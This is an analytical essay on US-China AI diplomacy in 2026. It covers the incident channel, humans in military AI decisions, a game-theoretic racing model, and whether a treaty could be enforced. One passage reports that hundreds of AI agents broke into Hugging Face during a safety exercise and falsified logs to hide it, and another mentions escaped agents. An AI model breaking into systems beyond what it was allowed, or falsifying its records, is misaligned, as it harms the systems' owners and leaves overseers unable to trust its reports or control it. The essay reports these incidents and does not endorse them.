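The first AI dialogue took place in the United States in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. China's commerce ministry announced it, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in Taiwan's United Daily News, reports that Bessent and He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles trade with Washington, chaired the dialogue. The same two officials were therefore negotiating over both AI and tariffs.

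### What the two governments published in September

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own account of what they had agreed about AI, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
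| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", a term Musk used to mean a system smarter than any human. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. But the Chinese text used "AI", as did the Chinese state news agency's report, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026).

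The two texts are otherwise very similar. The incident channel is the only practical measure in them, and neither text commits anyone to test a model, delay one or let the other side inspect it.

### How the incident channel could work

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The US and Chinese governments haven't said which incidents would justify using it. The American broadcaster VOA asked several specialists which incidents might.

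Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Such incidents have already happened. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

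For a warning to be useful, several things would have to happen:

1. The developer notices that its agent has gone wrong. Falsified logs would make this harder.
2. The developer tells its own government. Triolo thinks both countries first need rules that oblige large AI companies to report serious incidents.
3. Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on grave physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
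4. The warning reaches someone who can act on it. Triolo expects this to require dedicated technical staff. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

Public statements don't cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The severity levels in TC260's emergency guide for companies might help Chinese officials propose a threshold for alerts.

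A warning could also be embarrassing or dangerous to send. An American official who reported an escaped agent might have to explain how it got out, and would thereby reveal some of an American model's weaknesses to Beijing. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. The recipient would also have to judge whether the incident was an accident.

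Even so, the two governments want nearly the same thing from the channel. Each wants early warning of dangers from the other's models, which it cannot produce by itself.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne published the Reuters report as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

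This understanding rests on Bessent's account. According to VOA, none of the written statements released after the talks included it. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on Xinhua's summary, reports that Xi asked both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. Bessent was in the room, which makes his account more reliable than a rumour, but he also presented the understanding as one of the trip's main achievements.

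He described the understanding in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but later in the interview he said that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The second version would allow a general to order an attack and leave a drone to choose its own targets, which the first would rule out. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

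Having a human involved may also achieve little in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI's recommendations unless somebody clearly defines which decisions people must make.

Defence officials from the two countries already meet regularly and could in principle write such definitions. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington in early November, and another in Shanghai later that month on avoiding unsafe encounters. The militaries have also been working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but disagreements within the American administration have slowed it. A written rule on military AI would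 probably be harder still, because an observer can photograph a near-collision between ships but can't see how much a commander relied on software.

### Whether the November round took place

The AI dialogue was supposed to meet again in November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

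The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen does not seem to have counted as this round. Shortly afterwards, United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, still described the next dialogue as due that month. Whether the 27 November meeting took place is unconfirmed.

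Abiri suggested that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Each side would have something to contribute, since China has an approval process for chatbots and the United States has more experience testing for dangerous abilities.

### How the topics relate to party rule

In or around the talks, officials and specialists have raised four topics that could bear on the party's hold on power. The table starts with the topic closest to what Chinese security officials already warn about.

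| Topic | How it could threaten party rule | What Beijing needs from Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by non-state groups | Terrorists or other enemies of the party could use AI to disable power or banking | Information about attackers, and safeguards on American models |
| Human control of AI | An AI that escapes human control also escapes the party's | Tests and restraint by American developers |
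| Rogue agents | An agent could shut down hospitals or other services and cause public anger | Prompt warning when an American agent escapes |
| Nuclear command | A mistaken launch could destroy the state that the party governs | Confidence that humans control American weapons |

All four would threaten any Chinese government, including a democratic one, and most would threaten the American government too. This makes them suitable for an agreement, but it also makes Beijing's interest in them weak evidence that it fears for party rule in particular.

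Information control does not appear in either of the September texts or in Xinhua's account of Shenzhen. The closest Chinese wording is Xi's September proposal that the two countries "guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", as quoted by ChinaTechNews.com. Chinese officials could count a true report of a protest as malicious use, but the phrase also covers ordinary hacking. On the American side, Sullivan says terrorists might use AI for disinformation that destabilises governments, among other things. That would worry Beijing too, although the two governments would disagree about what counts as disinformation.

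Beijing may have left speech out because it expected Washington to refuse, or because it has more allies on the subject at the UN. The party's fear of dissent is better supported by evidence than its other fears, but it has so far contributed nothing visible to the bilateral agreements.

### Why shared fear need not bring restraint

Musk and Hinton expect governments to cooperate because all of them would lose if AI escaped human control. But two governments can both fear this and still race towards it, as the calculation below shows. Its numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

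Suppose each country can either race to build more powerful AI or hold back. Let:

- *B* be the gain from racing while the other holds back;
- *C* be the cost of being left behind;
- *L* be the loss each country suffers in a disaster;
- *p₁* be the probability of disaster if one country races, and *p₂* the probability if both do.

If both hold back, each gets 0. If both race, neither gains an advantage, and each has an expected loss of *p₂L*. A country that races alone gets *B* − *p₁L*. The other country gets −*C* − *p₁L*, because a disaster would hurt it too.

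A country should therefore answer restraint with restraint if *p₁L* is greater than *B*. If its rival is racing, it should hold back only if (*p₂* − *p₁*)*L* is greater than *C*. This second condition counts only the risk the country would add by joining the race, since the rival is already creating the rest.

Take *B* = 10, *C* = 20 and *L* = 100, and compare two levels of risk.

| Outcome for one country | *p₁* = 0.05, *p₂* = 0.08 | *p₁* = 0.20, *p₂* = 0.30 |
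|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races and the rival holds back | +5 | −10 |
| It holds back and the rival races | −25 | −40 |
| Both race | −8 | −30 |

At the lower risk, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both end up with −8, although they could have had 0. An agreement would help them, but each would be tempted to break it.

At the higher risk, a country no longer wants to race alone. If it thinks its rival will hold back, it should hold back too, because 0 is better than −10. If it thinks its rival will race, it should still race, because −30 is better than −40. With these numbers, each country should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. The greater shared danger makes cooperation possible, but it also makes a failure to cooperate much worse.

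Fear for party rule raises *L* for Beijing in this calculation, but only for dangers that cross borders. If a Chinese chatbot criticises Xi, the CAC can deal with the company on its own, and American restraint makes no difference. American restraint could matter for an escaped American agent, or a foreign open-weight model that people smuggle past the firewall, because the CAC can't deal with the developer in the same way.

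Suppose the party's fear of losing power in a disaster raises Beijing's *L* from 100 to 150. At the higher risk, Beijing should then hold back if it sees more than a 20% chance that Washington will too, rather than needing more than a 50% chance. It should still race if it is sure that Washington is racing. The fear makes Beijing more willing to risk an agreement, but the effect is smaller than Musk's account suggests.

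The same fear could also make Beijing more worried about being left behind, because party leaders may think that a United States with far better AI could undermine their rule. If this raised *C* from 20 to 35, it would cancel the effect of the larger *L*, and Beijing would again need a 50% chance that Washington would hold back. Better surveillance could also raise *B*, as Gallagher's objection to Musk implies.

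The calculation leaves out that real governments choose many times, can punish each other for cheating, and may disagree about the risk. The two countries are also unequal. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a discussion quoted by VOA that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to think it can catch up. A government in either position may expect to gain from racing a little longer. McGuire thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that the relationship allows.

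### Other reasons for Beijing's interest

Beijing has several reasons to talk about AI that have little to do with fear for party rule.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese customers' access to advanced chips, including chips they rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi gave Trump an unusually warm welcome. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that Beijing needs to stop the controls from escalating, and that "Trump is Xi's best option". On this view, the AI talks are partly a way to keep Trump friendly.

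**Trade stability.** The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027, and Beijing wants to extend it. The AI dialogue takes place within the trade consultations. But AI is an awkward subject for a government that only wants stable relations. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that progress would be much easier on farm trade than on AI or chips (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

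Talks with Washington present China as one of two powers responsible for AI, and support its claim to lead on AI at the UN and in its new international organisation. A desire for standing abroad could therefore explain speeches and the announcement of a dialogue. It explains less well why Beijing would want a working incident channel, because foreign audiences would see little of what was sent through it.

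Mythos, an American model, alarmed officials in both countries in April 2026, and the two governments agreed at their May summit to hold new talks. American companies had the most dangerous cyber tools, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents could misuse such abilities without being told to. Beijing can improve its own defences but can't inspect or withdraw an American model.

The cyber explanation fits the incident channel best, and trade and chips best explain why trade negotiators run it. Neither explanation requires the party to fear for its rule. The motives can overlap, because a cyberattack that cut off power to Shanghai would be both an economic and a political problem. If Beijing got chips through a deal and then stopped attending the AI dialogue, that would suggest it had cared less about AI risk than about access to technology.

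Washington also worries about cyberattacks, but Bessent blames China for them. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times report, quotes his claim that "any SI-based attack" comes from Chinese models. However, agents built with OpenAI models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. If Bessent believes that only Chinese models are dangerous, he may be slow to warn Beijing about an American one.

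### The dispute over slowing down

The 2026 agreements are about exchanging information. Neither government has agreed to slow down AI development, although several heads of American AI companies called for stricter regulation in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that such regulation would need cooperation with China.

Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed his warnings as "fearmongering" meant to give the United States an advantage. Trump similarly called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to ChinaTechNews.com.

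Chinese critics could find some support for their suspicion in the essay itself. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead "authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party", because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed down more. He also wanted to keep that lead "as large as possible". To Beijing, this looks like a request to cooperate while American controls keep China behind. By the calculation above, a bigger lead means Washington loses less by holding back, but it gives Beijing more reason to fear being left behind.

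In an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, questions whether Washington would ever consider its lead large enough. She recalls asking people there how far ahead was far enough and getting no clear answer. She argues that Americans keep finding new reasons to think China is about to win, even though Chinese models have remained months behind on general tests of ability.

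She examines several of these reasons:

- **Talent.** A few well-known researchers have returned to China from the United States. But of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips.
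- **Data.** China's surveillance system collects enormous amounts, but raw data is a poor substitute for the specialised data that companies increasingly use in the later stages of training. Chinese companies still buy some of that data from abroad.

Qian concludes that anxiety about China could become a permanent argument against regulation. Her evidence is good for judging whether a short American slowdown would let China overtake, but less useful for a long one, which would give China more time to make better chips. If the American lead is only a few months, Amodei's rule allows only a short pause, even if nobody exaggerates China's strengths.

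Trump's position has varied. At the Shenzhen summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "stifle" the technology, according to VOA. Frudd reports that he then told a Fox News correspondent that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided that these didn't destroy trillions of dollars in value. The statements are compatible if by "moderate regulations" he means rules negotiated only between the US and China. Both make it unlikely that he would support a treaty limiting how fast companies may develop AI.

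### Whether a treaty could work in a one-party state

Some advocates want a much stronger agreement than either government has discussed. *A Narrow Path*, a plan published by the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a 20-year halt to developing superintelligence. Under the plan, each country would have a regulator with enough political independence to stop training runs and close companies.

Critics object that the party doesn't let regulators act independently of it on important matters, and that leaders who fear for their rule would be especially reluctant to create an independent one. An official could order the regulator to overlook a project, and courts and newspapers would be unlikely to expose him.

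Local officials benefit from successful companies in their area, so they may also help those companies avoid national rules. When Beijing tried to reduce air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors. A city that had invested heavily in an AI company could similarly help it evade a limit on computing power.

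These objections don't rule out every agreement. International inspectors visit civil nuclear sites in China even though the country's nuclear regulators answer to the party. A treaty could rely on such inspections and on competent central officials instead of requiring regulators to be independent of the party. The party's fear might even help enforcement, because leaders who thought a secret project could threaten their rule would want to know about it.

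AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons, however. Sullivan points out that inspectors can count missiles but can't count algorithms or easily discover everything a model can do. The same model may help both a scientist and an attacker, so a ban on dangerous systems could take away useful ones.

Beijing's incentives could also change after it signed an agreement. As long as China needs foreign chips, other countries can punish a breach by withholding them. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they are allowed to buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own, though he thinks it is "probably many years behind". Once China could make enough advanced chips, the threat of withholding them would do little to deter a breach.
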